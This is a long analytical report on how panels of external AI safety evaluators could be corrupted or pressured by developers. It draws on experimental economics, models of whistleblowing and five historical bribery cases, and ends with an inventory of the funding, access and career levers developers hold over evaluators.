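The main result held when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in the United Kingdom, and doubling the payments made no difference. Lying seemed to fall when players received an extra £2 in every round, whether or not they matched, though that difference could be due to chance. Wouda and colleagues repeated the game in 2017. FORRT's *The collaborative roots of corruption*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty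 in a dice-rolling experiment*, they found a similar pattern but a smaller effect.

The larger body of evidence also points to a smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. In the 32 treatments that used the repeated game with equal pay, B players reported a match in 52% of rounds, three times the honest rate but far below 81.5%. B players were again more likely to be dishonest when their partners were. When A always reported a 6, 68% of B players matched every time, compared with 26% when A did not.

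Lying also increased as the game went on, though slowly. Leib and colleagues scored each pair from 0% for honest reporting to 100% for the largest possible gain from lying. Pairs in which A reported a 6 in the first round averaged 52%, and the rest averaged 20%. This fits the idea that a small first step leads to larger ones, but people who are ready to lie in the first round would probably lie later anyway.

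In the pooled data, people did not lie significantly more or less when they were paid equally, which weakens Weisel and Shalvi's finding that people lie most when they share the profits equally. Groups of three did not lie significantly more or less than pairs, and there were too few larger groups to conclude much about panels of five or nine.

Averages like these should be treated with some caution. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that even similar-looking experiments in a 2019 meta-analysis of individual lying differed too much to combine. Leib and colleagues adapted their scoring from that meta-analysis, and their own results varied widely between treatments. This is less of a problem for comparisons within a single kind of game, such as how partners influence each other.

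### From dice to professional evaluators

Participants in these experiments were about 26 years old on average, played for small sums and faced no punishment. An AI evaluator who signs a false report can lose a career and may put other people in danger. Leib and colleagues found less lying when it harmed a third party, although this depended on the kind of game. They also found much less lying in field studies, where the average score was 13%, than in laboratory studies, where it was 47%. Most of the field studies still used dice or similar tasks, so even the lower figure is weak evidence of how often professionals would falsify a report.

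The games might also understate the danger. Evaluators work with the same colleagues for years instead of 20 rounds, and in sequential games like the paired dice game, lying increased with the amount at stake. The choice of people also matters. In one experiment in the pooled data, Gross and De Dreu sorted participants beforehand by whether they tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers scored 16%, and pairs of rule breakers scored 41%.

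The experiments make it plausible that one evaluator's open dishonesty makes it easier for the next to be dishonest. They offer no direct evidence on whether shared guilt then keeps people quiet, because no player could report a partner and nobody faced a penalty. The support for that claim comes from the reporting condition and from real cases.

### Waiting for somebody else to report

Even a clean member may stay silent if she is not the only one who knows. The reporting condition assumes that her report is worth the full *v* to her, but it is worth less if a colleague might expose the scheme anyway. If the chance of that is 10%, her report is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108 to her, still more than the retaliation of 100. If the chance is 25%, it is worth only 90, so she leaves the reporting to her colleagues, who may be reasoning in the same way.

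*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this problem, in which one person has to make a sacrifice for everyone to benefit. Each would rather someone else did it, but if nobody does, they all lose.

Suppose exposure is worth $400,000 to each of *n* honest members who know about a bribe, and the retaliation costs whoever reports $100,000, a quarter as much. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the solution in which all members behave alike, each reporting with the same probability *p*. A member who reports is certain of $300,000. One who stays silent gets $400,000 if anybody else reports, and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent is one quarter:

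(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4

The chance that nobody reports is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = (1/4)^(n/(n − 1))

This is 6% with two members and 18% with five. The last column of the table shows a simpler model in which each member has a fixed 20% chance of talking, whatever the others do.

| Members who know | Volunteer's dilemma: chance that each reports | Volunteer's dilemma: chance that nobody reports | Fixed 20% chance each: chance that nobody reports |
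|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 64% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 11% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, adding members makes silence more likely because each relies more on the others to speak up, but the chance of silence never exceeds 25%. In the simpler model, secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. This is the usual view that larger groups leak more, and it fits people who talk for their own reasons, such as a bad conscience or a grudge, or who reveal the secret by accident in a careless email.

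Experiments mostly support the usual view once groups are large. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia decide once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, but each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. Among groups of three, only 67% had one when volunteering cost €5, and 41% when it cost €8. Kopányi-Peuker reports that in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), which used groups of 2 to 12, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were still more likely to have a volunteer.

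The bystander experiments of the 1960s do not contradict this. Darley and Latané found that a person was less likely to report an emergency when more bystanders were present, but each group had only one real participant. The others were assistants, so the experiments could not show whether a real group would have failed to act.

The volunteer's dilemma is most likely to apply to a small group of honest people who know that the others know, share the same reasons for reporting and lose little by waiting. That could describe a panel of three or five. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers a model that fits both patterns by assuming that people dislike not knowing the odds. In this model, the chance that someone volunteers may fall at first as a small group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

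Waiting can do harm even if someone eventually reports. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in two-thirds of those, only in the last moments. Evaluators who wait that long may not report until after the launch. A panel could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance who will report, since the theory also has solutions in which exactly one member reports every time.

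None of this helps much when every member has taken a share of the bribe. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that a member gains more from exposure than she loses by reporting. The complicit member in the first table would lose 330 through lost income, extra punishment and retaliation, and gain only 120 from exposure. She would stay silent even if she were sure that nobody else would speak, and ten members in her position would do the same. Larger complicit groups can still leak through accidents and quarrels, or because one member cares far more about the truth than the others.

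### When a report can be traced to its author

A developer can retaliate against an evaluator for reporting misconduct only if it has some idea who made the report. Few people outside an AI company see its internal material, so those who report what they saw are easy to trace. For example, a complaint that relied on internal logs available only to METR's team at Anthropic could have come from only six people outside the company.

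An anonymous hotline does not fully solve this, because the regulator's response can also point to the informant. If inspectors turn up a week after an evaluation and ask for one particular log, the developer can guess who told them about it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows and could report it. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

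Suppose a regulator investigates after every complaint and never otherwise. The developer threatens to cut off its evaluator's access if anyone investigates. An investigation would prove that the evaluator had complained. If the evaluator values its access more than exposing the truth, it keeps quiet and there is no investigation. The developer loses nothing by making the threat, because it never has to carry it out.

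If the regulator also investigates some evaluations at random, the developer can no longer tell from an investigation whether its evaluator complained. If it carries out its threat, it may ruin someone who did as it asked, lose a cooperative partner and risk a lawsuit. If it doesn't, the next evaluator has less reason to believe its threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to monitors' reports can stop them from reporting at all. Random investigations cost money and disturb honest developers, but they help protect anyone who reports.

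People who have been successfully threatened don't complain, so a low number of complaints can mean that there is little corruption or that people are afraid to report it. Suppose two countries each hold 100 AI evaluations a year. In the first, 10 are corrupt and insiders report half of them, which makes five complaints. In the second, 40 are corrupt but insiders dare to report only one in 20, which makes two. If the second country then protects its evaluators well enough that they report 40% of cases, and corruption falls to 30 evaluations, complaints rise to 12. A minister who judged the policy by the number of complaints would think it had failed.

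If a regulator waits for several people to make the same accusation, their reports may also be uninformative. A lone accuser risks retaliation for nothing, so a colleague's report makes one's own worthwhile, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it makes one's own unnecessary. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) modelled an offender with several potential victims. If the punishment is large compared with what the offender gains, an offender who has wronged one person becomes less willing to wrong another. A victim therefore has reason to think that the others have nothing to report and that she would be the only accuser. They show that accusations can then reveal almost nothing about who is guilty while offences remain common, and one remedy they propose is a smaller punishment.

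An early draft of a second paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), reached a similar result for witnesses who risk retaliation. The result holds when a court adds up all the accusations to decide whether the defendant did anything wrong, then punishes severely. Both models are about victims and witnesses, so they fit a developer that threatens one or two panel members in private better than one that bribes the whole panel. A threatened evaluator might stay silent if the regulator would act only after a second complaint, since the developer may not have threatened anyone else.

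## Five cases in which a group was bribed

The five cases below concern a Roman jury, the New York police, the government of Peru, the International Olympic Committee and Olympic boxing. None involves AI, but in each, somebody used money or favours to win over several people whose job was to judge or check something honestly. In theory, a briber can buy a panel cheaply and rely on its members to protect one another. Real schemes also involve middlemen who keep the money, accomplices who quarrel and officials who would rather not know about the bribery.

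### The jury of Oppianicus, 74 BC

In 74 BC a Roman court convicted a knight named Oppianicus of trying to poison his stepson, Cluentius. Romans argued for years about who had bribed the jury. Most of the surviving detail comes from *Pro Cluentio* (translated into English by H. G. Hodge, 1927), the speech Cicero gave in 66 BC in defence of Cluentius, whose accuser said he had paid for the conviction.

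There were 32 jurors and a tie counted as an acquittal, so Oppianicus needed 16 votes. According to Cicero, he gave 640,000 sesterces to a juror called Staienus, who was to pay 40,000 each to 16 others and add his own vote as a seventeenth. Staienus later claimed that the money was meant to reconcile Oppianicus with his stepson. Cicero replied that 640,000 was an odd sum for a reconciliation but exactly enough to pay 16 jurors 40,000 each.

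Staienus saw that he would have to hand out the money if Oppianicus went free, but that Oppianicus could hardly ask for it back if convicted. So he promised bribes to the jurors he thought corrupt, kept the money, and told them that Oppianicus had let them down. Oppianicus had asked for an open vote, as defendants then could, so that Staienus would know whom to pay. The honest jurors waited for the disreputable ones to vote first, hoping to work out who had bribed the court. When Staienus and two of his associates promptly voted guilty, some of the others suspected that the prosecution had paid them, and so voted "not proven". Only five jurors voted to acquit.

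The scheme came out because Oppianicus wanted his money back. He confronted Staienus at another man's house while witnesses hid nearby, and Staienus had to return it. Meanwhile Oppianicus's advocate, also a tribune of the people, told angry crowds that the jury had taken money to convict an innocent man. The court's president was soon convicted on technical grounds. Staienus and another juror were later convicted of treason, and two more jurors of electoral corruption. The men who accused those two had been convicted of the same offence, and regained their full rights by exposing another offender.

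Cicero is a poor witness to who paid, because he was an advocate whose case depended on the money having come from Oppianicus. Years earlier, as a prosecutor, he had cited the same trial as an example of corrupt justice. When his opponent read this out, he answered that an advocate's speeches serve the case and don't contain his own considered opinions. According to the translator's notes, reproduced on the website Attalus, Cicero later boasted of having thrown dust in the judges' eyes, and both sides most probably paid. A court rejected an accusation that a juror took 400,000 sesterces from Cluentius, ten times what Staienus was promising.

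By the time of Cicero's speech, Rome had repealed the law that let defendants choose an open vote, and senators were no longer the only jurors. But a secret ballot protects a jury from bribery only if the briber can't find out how jurors voted. In 73 BC, the advocate Hortensius had the voting tablets in another trial marked so that he could check whether the jurors he had bribed voted as he had paid them to.

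### The New York police "pad"

The Knapp Commission, which Mayor John Lindsay set up in 1970, investigated corruption in the New York police. At a hearing in October 1971, preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Knapp Commission Hearings* (1971), a witness distinguished a "score" from a "pad". A score was a single payoff. After a bar fight, for example, a policeman might take money to make his arrests on the pavement, because arrests inside could lose the owner his liquor licence. A pad was a regular payment that a whole squad shared equally. Owners of bowling alleys and other places where young people met paid into one.

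Any officer in a squad can make an arrest without a vote, so a bowling-alley owner who paid four officers out of five would still have had to worry about the fifth. In effect, he faced a panel that could act against him unless every member agreed not to. This may be why all the officers received the same amount, since each one's silence was worth about the same to him.

New members were a risk to the others. According to the commission's final report, as quoted in a study from John Jay College's Criminal Justice Center, squads gave a newly assigned plainclothesman no share for about two months while they checked that he was reliable. They made up the lost earnings afterwards. Expecting this money gave him a reason to keep quiet during the trial period, and accepting it made him as complicit as the rest. An officer who refused his share would have stood out at once and given his colleagues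 reason to be wary of him.

Frank Serpico, a patrolman, was one of the officers who refused bribes. According to The Village Voice's *What Frank Serpico Started*, he and Sergeant David Durk described the corruption among plainclothesmen to an assistant to Mayor Lindsay and to the city's investigations commissioner in 1967. Durk had already told the assistant about the drug trade in 1966. Lindsay appointed the commission only in 1970, after the New York Times published what the two men knew. Other officers then testified against their colleagues.

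The commission found widespread corruption. According to EBSCO's *Knapp Commission*, it divided the officers involved into "meat-eaters," who went looking for bribes, and "grass-eaters," who accepted bribes they were offered. The pad suited grass-eaters because they only had to accept an envelope that everybody else was accepting too.

Dismissals, prosecutions and a large reorganisation followed. Akarinohon's *Knapp Commission*, an encyclopedia entry, credits a new police commissioner, Patrick Murphy, with testing officers' honesty, transferring huge numbers of senior staff, rotating people through critical jobs and acting against citizens who offered bribes. Control over postings was also worth money. The Village Voice reports that a bookmaker was convicted of contempt for refusing to answer questions about bribes of up to $5,000 to move certain detectives into the narcotics division. The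 two-month trial shows that squads already knew how to absorb newcomers. An officer moved alone would have joined a squad whose pad was already running, so moving officers one at a time might have changed little.

### Montesinos and the price of television

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s, under President Alberto Fujimori. On paper, Peru had the institutions a democracy needs to restrain its government, including courts, a free press and an opposition in Congress. Montesinos bribed people in all three. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) compares the prices he paid.

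The typical bribe to the owner of a television channel was about 100 times larger than the typical bribe to a politician, which was somewhat larger than the typical bribe to a judge. One channel cost five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check on Montesinos, because he was willing to pay the most to remove it. Television can turn citizens against a government, and if citizens don't know what is happening, little prevents the government from buying politicians and judges. They quote a general who told a meeting of officers and television executives in 1999, "If we do not control the television, we do not do anything."

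The size of the bribes also reflects what the recipients would accept. A politician's bribe was several times his official income, while a few thousand dollars a month might not have tempted a rich television owner.

The difference may also come partly from how many people Montesinos needed. If one politician asks too much, a government that wants a majority can approach another. Votes can also be very cheap when none of them decides the outcome, as Dal Bó's pivotal bribes show. Television channels can't replace each other in this way. Paying five of them to keep quiet doesn't stop a sixth from broadcasting the story, so every owner can hold out for a high price. The low price of politicians is therefore weak evidence that Congress mattered little, since it may only show that Congress was easy to buy.

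Montesinos filmed many of his deals, which gave him proof against the people he paid. But in September 2000 Canal N, a small cable channel he had not bought, broadcast a film of him handing cash to an opposition congressman. Fujimori's government fell within three months, and Peruvian courts later sent both Fujimori and Montesinos to prison.

### Salt Lake City and the Olympic vote

In 1991 members of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) chose Nagano, Japan, over Salt Lake City by four votes to host the 1998 Winter Olympics, as Sports Illustrated's *Breaking Point* (1999) recounts. The Salt Lake team believed that Nagano had won by going to extremes to befriend IOC members. According to Japanese media, Nagano's bid committee spent an average of $22,000 on each of 62 visiting members, though nobody can check this because the bid committee destroyed its records.

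Salt Lake City decided to compete in the same way. According to Mallon's *The Olympic Bribery Scandal* (2000), one of the goals its bid committee adopted in October 1991 was to build "long-term, vote influencing relationships with IOC members". In 1995 the city won the 2002 Games.

Members received many benefits other than cash. Thirteen people, including at least six close relatives of members, got almost $400,000 in scholarships and similar help. The bid and organising committees paid over $111,000 to the son of the member from Swaziland. A company gave a job to the son of a South Korean member, and the bid committee reimbursed the company for his salary. Jean-Claude Ganga, from the Republic of the Congo, received more than $115,000 in family travel, free medical care for himself and his relatives, a $60,000 profit on a land deal and about $70,000 in unexplained payments. Investigators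 also found a request for payments to Zema Gadir, supposedly the daughter of a Sudanese member, who had no daughter and whose own initials spelled "Zema".

IOC members voted by secret ballot, so the bid committee could not make payment depend on how they voted. It had to buy goodwill years in advance and hope that it lasted. Giving so early also made the scheme easier to excuse. The inquiry led by former US senator George Mitchell called the process "gift creep", which the Bangor Daily News explained as a gradual escalation from tokens of appreciation to bribery.

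Bid committees elsewhere knew about the bribery. Sportcal quotes a note from the files of Atlanta's successful bid for the 1996 Games about a member who "will sell his vote, and will do so openly". The former head of Sydney's bid said in December 1998 that a man outside the IOC had once offered to deliver African votes for the right price. He might have kept the money, as Staienus did, since a city that paid him could not have checked whether it reached anyone. Cities had little reason to report any of this, because losers might want to bid again and most had also spent money on members. Mitchell told The Christian Science Monitor that the Salt Lake organisers had joined a culture that was "already flourishing".

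On 24 November 1998 a local television station reported that Salt Lake City's organisers were paying the university costs of a late member's daughter. Less than three weeks later Marc Hodler, a Swiss member, told reporters that at least 5 to 7% of his colleagues had taken or asked for bribes. His estimate was probably too low. *Top 2 Salt Lake Officials Focus of Report on IOC* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that the organising committee's own ethics panel named two dozen members in February 1999, more than a fifth of the total. The IOC's inquiry found that at least 18 of 115 had taken advantage of the bid, the Los Angeles Times reported in March. That is enough to decide a vote as close as the one in 1991, though far from a majority. Salt Lake City might have won the 1995 vote without bribes, since Deseret News reported that Olympic officials around the world considered its proposal the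 best on merit.

Four members resigned and the IOC expelled six. In December 1999 it adopted all 50 proposals of a reform commission, according to Olympedia's *Olympic Bribery Scandal*. Members could no longer visit bidding cities, most would serve eight-year terms, and the IOC would disclose more about its finances. It also set up an ethics commission.

The law had less effect. Prosecutors charged two leaders of the bid, but a judge acquitted them. Mitchell's panel wanted the IOC to count as a public international organisation, so that the American law against bribing foreign officials would cover its members. The head of the OECD, the body behind the international convention on such bribery, replied that the IOC did not meet the definition. Most AI evaluators are private organisations, so a law about public officials might not cover them either, although some countries also punish bribery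 between private parties.

### Boxing judges at Rio

Amateur boxing had a reputation for crooked decisions long before the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. In 2021 its governing body, then called AIBA, hired a team led by Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate the Rio tournament. The team's first report, *Independent Investigation of the AIBA Boxing Competitions* (2021), concluded that officials had manipulated bouts there and had practised doing so at the qualifying tournaments.

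Five judges scored each bout, and a computer picked three of the scores at random to count. In principle this made bribery harder, except for someone who could choose all five judges. If three of the five are corrupt and the other two score honestly for the opponent, corrupt judges supply at least two of the three counted scores in seven of the ten possible draws, so the scheme works 70% of the time. To be certain of the result, the briber needs four judges.

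AIBA's rules divided the choice of judges for each bout among several bodies. One commission nominated suitable judges, a separate Draw Commission assigned them to bouts, and a supervisor checked the assignments for neutrality. McLaren's team found that in practice the executive director chose the judges for Rio himself, and that he and the president chose the officials who were supposed to assign and supervise them. One supervisor at an earlier tournament said he took judges off certain bouts for lack of neutrality, then found them officiating anyway.

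The team concluded that officials fixed some bouts for money, occasionally for six-figure sums, and others to thank national federations or host countries for their support. Many of the judges seem to have worked for much less. They came from modest backgrounds and wanted to be invited to the next tournament, because an appointment brought travel and status that their day jobs did not.

Cruder bribes sometimes failed. At the 2015 Asian championships in Bangkok, a judge gave six others bribes of $5,000 each, hidden in toothpaste tubes or something similar. The money was returned, and AIBA sent the briber home. In Doha the same year, according to AIBA's records, a judge offered the president of Cuba's federation $20,000 to let a Chinese boxer win. The president refused, reported the offer, and apparently had a recording. AIBA did not discipline the judge, who later officiated at two more qualifying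 tournaments.

The most influential judges were seven professionals whom AIBA had employed full-time since 2012. They and their allies signalled to each other at ringside by leaning forward, touching an ear or looking towards one corner. When honest officials learned the signals, the group changed them. The group later switched to telling judges the result in advance. According to Countryman's *Boxing fixed at 2016 Games*, officials at Rio told judges in the morning who should win that day.

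Judges who ignored the signals on a corrupt panel risked looking incompetent. The full-time judges argued that professionals should all reach similar scores, and anyone whose score differed from the rest could expect a poor mark and no more major tournaments. One judge who refused to cooperate at a tournament in Bulgaria said that several colleagues got a key to the judge's hotel room from the front desk, came in drunk late at night and warned that things would not go well. The judge immediately told a member of AIBA's executive committee, but McLaren's team found no sign of an investigation. Judges who resisted typically didn't go to Rio.

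Two disputed results at the Games caused a public outcry. AIBA appointed a committee of its own people to investigate. After about four months, the committee reported "no credible evidence" of corruption among the full-time judges, but it found that the executive director had the means to control results. Five years later, McLaren's team had the advantages of independence, over 40 key interviews and nearly two million documents.

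Even so, the evidence has gaps. Many witnesses, including people who had already left the sport, would speak only in confidence, and some of what they said was hearsay. The president had dismissed one important named witness, a former executive director, who admitted passing on the president's request to favour Turkish boxers. The original records of which judges had drawn which bouts at Rio were missing from AIBA's offices. McLaren told reporters that the number of manipulated bouts was "in the vicinity of 11, perhaps less", according to AP's *Boxing bouts fixed at 2016 Olympics, investigation finds*. In McLaren Global Sport Solutions' *Independent Investigation Reveals Boxing Officials Manipulated Results* (2021), he said that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

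Earlier reforms had helped create the problem. Until the 2008 Olympics, national federations nominated judges and could press them for favours. AIBA took over the selection to stop this, then hired its full-time judges so they would depend less on their home countries, but they came to depend on the executive director instead. After Rio, AIBA removed him and suspended judges. But McLaren's third report found manipulation at seven tournaments between 2016 and 2021 (CNW, *Independent Boxing Investigation Reveals Bout Manipulation Continued After the Rio Olympics*, 2021). By then, the IOC had suspended AIBA and run the boxing at the Tokyo Olympics itself. AIBA, now the IBA, said in response to the first report that it had already carried out extensive reforms (IBA, 2021).

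### What recurs, and what AI evaluation shares

| Case | Whose agreement the buyer needed | Main reward | What kept people quiet | How it came out | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppianicus | 16 of 32 jurors | Promised cash | Each juror's own guilt | The buyer asked for a refund | No more open votes; wider juries |
| New York police | Every officer in the squad | Equal monthly shares | Shared guilt; vetting of newcomers | Two officers, then the press | Transfers, rotation, honesty tests |
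| Peru | A majority in Congress; every major channel | Cash | Films of the deals | An unbought channel showed a film | Prison for the leaders |
| Salt Lake City | A majority of IOC voters | Gifts, scholarships, jobs | Gifts that passed for hospitality | Local television, then a member | No visits to bidding cities; ethics commission |
| Rio boxing | Enough of five judges, or whoever assigned them | Future appointments | Fear of losing appointments | Disputed bouts, then an outside inquiry | Suspensions; the IOC took over in Tokyo |

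Insiders complained early in several of these cases, without result. Serpico and Durk went to city officials three years before the mayor appointed a commission, and AIBA never disciplined the judge who offered $20,000 in Doha. Such complaints often went to people who worked for the organisation they would embarrass. Progress usually came after a newspaper, a television station or an outside investigator learned of the story. This fits the prices in Peru, where Montesinos paid most to keep the story off the air. A developer that controls what its evaluators may publish has some of the power over publicity that Montesinos was paying for, even if it got this power honestly, by contract.

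The cases also differ in ways that matter for prevention. Guilt alone seems to have silenced a squad that took equal shares. In boxing, many of those who kept quiet had taken no money but depended on the people who handed out the work, so an investigator who looked only for bribes would have missed them.

Of the five cases, boxing most closely resembles AI evaluation. The Rio Olympics had 36 boxing referees and judges, and the pool of AI evaluators is also small. In both fields, the same people meet repeatedly, those being judged have far more at stake than the judges, and a judge who causes trouble may not be invited back. In most arrangements so far, AI developers also choose their own evaluators, a power that AIBA's executive director had to take from others.

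But an AI panel should be harder to corrupt than these groups were. Unlike a boxing match, a test can often be repeated by a second team on the same model, if the developer allows it. An evaluation organisation, unlike a single judge, has staff who may object or tell others. AI evaluators also publish under their own names and explain their reasoning, so a false report requires more work than a false score. Since no law yet requires a developer to obtain their approval, their verdicts are probably worth less to a briber than an Olympic medal or a jury's acquittal. That last protection would disappear if governments made the verdicts binding.

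However, few people outside an AI developer can see what its evaluators saw, whereas thousands watched the bouts at Rio and could see that some results looked wrong.

All five schemes are known because they failed to stay secret, so they may not be typical. Suppose that 80 out of 100 schemes involve two discreet people and 20 involve a large group. If 5% of the small schemes and half of the large ones are exposed, historians will have four small cases and ten large ones to study. They might conclude that most schemes involve a large group, even though 80% involve only two people. Greedy middlemen, filmed deals and drunken threats also make exposure more likely, so known cases will tend to overrepresent them too. A quiet understanding between one developer and two evaluators might leave no such evidence.

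These cases also don't show how often such groups become corrupt. Many juries and committees have had few members, high stakes and repeated dealings, and nobody has counted how many of them stayed honest.

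## Listing the ways an AI evaluator can be pressured

Anyone setting up a panel of AI evaluators can begin by listing what each member stands to gain or lose. The list should cover anything of value that a developer, funder or government could give an evaluator or take away, not just payments, since many of the boxing judges at Rio wanted their next appointment more than cash. For each item, it should record who controls it, whether it affects one member or all of them, and what evidence would be left if someone used it.

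Most of these items are ordinary parts of doing business. The real arrangements below show where evaluators could be pressured, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a finding.

### The inventory

| What someone could give or take away | Who controls it | Whom it affects | What sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fees | The developer, or whoever pays in its place | One member, or all if they have the same payer | Contracts and invoices |
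| Other contracts | The developer, often through its sales staff | Mostly large firms | Partnership announcements; customer accounts |
| Grants | Foundations, governments, private donors | Everyone with the same donor | Tax filings and donor lists |
| Compute credits | The developer | Anyone who tests its models | Usage records, but often nothing in the accounts |
| Access to models, data and staff | The developer | Potentially all members at once | Refusals and slow replies |
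| Selection for the next evaluation | Usually the developer | All members, and evaluators still hoping to join | Very little |
| Equity | The developer, investors, staff who own shares | One person or a whole firm | Share registers and staff declarations |
| Acquisition offers | The developer or its rivals | One firm and its owners | Board minutes, sometimes press reports |
| Future jobs | The developer | One person at a time | Often nothing until the person resigns |
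| Reputation | Developers, journalists, other evaluators | One member or the whole field | Public statements; private criticism may leave none |
| Legal threats | Usually the developer | One member, or all if they signed the same terms | Lawyers' letters, often confidential |

An appointing body should fill this in separately for the organisation, the team that does the work and the people who sign the report. A consultancy might earn 1% of its revenue from a developer while the partner who signs the report earns most of her bonus from that developer.

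### Fees and other contracts

The largest documented arrangement is Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will fund Accenture's part directly. It said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources," as AFP reported.

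ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) compares the sum, about $200 million a year from each company, with Accenture's revenue of $18.72 billion in one quarter. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture as fees, that would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue. Accenture could lose that without much trouble. Faculty, the specialist AI business that Accenture bought in March 2026 and that will lead the evaluations, might find the loss much harder. Being chosen is also valuable apart from the fees. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement, according to ABC Money, though they had already climbed about 50% since June.

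Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty wrote a damaging report, the Accenture consultants who sell Claude to clients might worry about their own work and complain to Faculty's managers, even if Anthropic threatened no one.

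Anthropic also depends on Accenture, because it would not want to lose a large customer that also brings it business. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but OpenAI could withdraw from it if Accenture ever evaluates OpenAI's models.

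On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. According to AFP, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the leading AI companies. Accenture would probably not meet that standard.

Switching to another large firm might not help. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) describes how PwC expanded its alliance with Anthropic in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Service partners* lists Deloitte. Accenture, PwC and Deloitte are competitors, but a panel of the three would be judging a company they all do business with.

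### Donors and free computing

METR has taken no fees from developers. Donations provide most of its funding, and METR says on its website that it cannot accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR also told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

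METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each cost $300,000 a year, $71 million would pay their salaries for more than four years, so METR could afford to fall out with a developer. But the developer could still refuse to show METR a model, however much money METR had.

Donors can also pressure an evaluator, especially if it has only one large donor. Few evaluators disclose as much about their funding as Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. *Our funding* lists its donations of $70,000 or more, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving, accounts for about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with stated amounts. Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says it asks for full editorial independence over anything it will publish.

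Donor lists also show connections between evaluators. METR and Epoch AI have both received money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also lists Britain's AI Security Institute as a supporter, so a panel that included both METR and the Institute would have one member that helps fund the other.

Free computing is easier to overlook. Developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without paying the usual price. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would disrupt more than one report. An appointing body should ask what the evaluator would have paid for such gifts. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, shows how to record them in *Financial Transparency*, which lists free access to OpenAI's products as a donation worth an estimated $120,000.

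### Access to models and people

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early statement by METR that it had run only informal pilots with AI companies and did not yet have formal access commitments. The 2026 agreements are more formal, but no law gives an outside evaluator a right of access, and a developer can decline to renew the agreements.

A developer can deny access even to a government institute. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the Institute had evaluated Anthropic's earlier models. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the government. A developer may have many reasons for withholding a model, including a tight schedule, but other evaluators will have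 noticed that developers can refuse them access.

Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three levels. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts METR alone at the top and SecureBio at the bottom, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. This makes sense because not every evaluator needs to see everything, but it also means that an evaluator could gain or lose access by changing levels.

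A developer can pressure an evaluator by replying slowly, which is harder to detect than an outright refusal. Suppose a developer used to answer an evaluator's questions within an hour, but takes a week after seeing a critical draft, and the evaluator's access to the model still expires on the original date. The staff may just be busy. An evaluator can make the pattern easier to see by keeping a dated log of every request and reply, which others could later compare with the logs of evaluators who wrote less critical drafts.

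Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information to an outside safety researcher. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI said it had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It also reports that the three dispute this account and say nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. CNBC reported that one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, every evaluator working with OpenAI could learn less from its staff, whatever the company intended.

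### Who gets chosen

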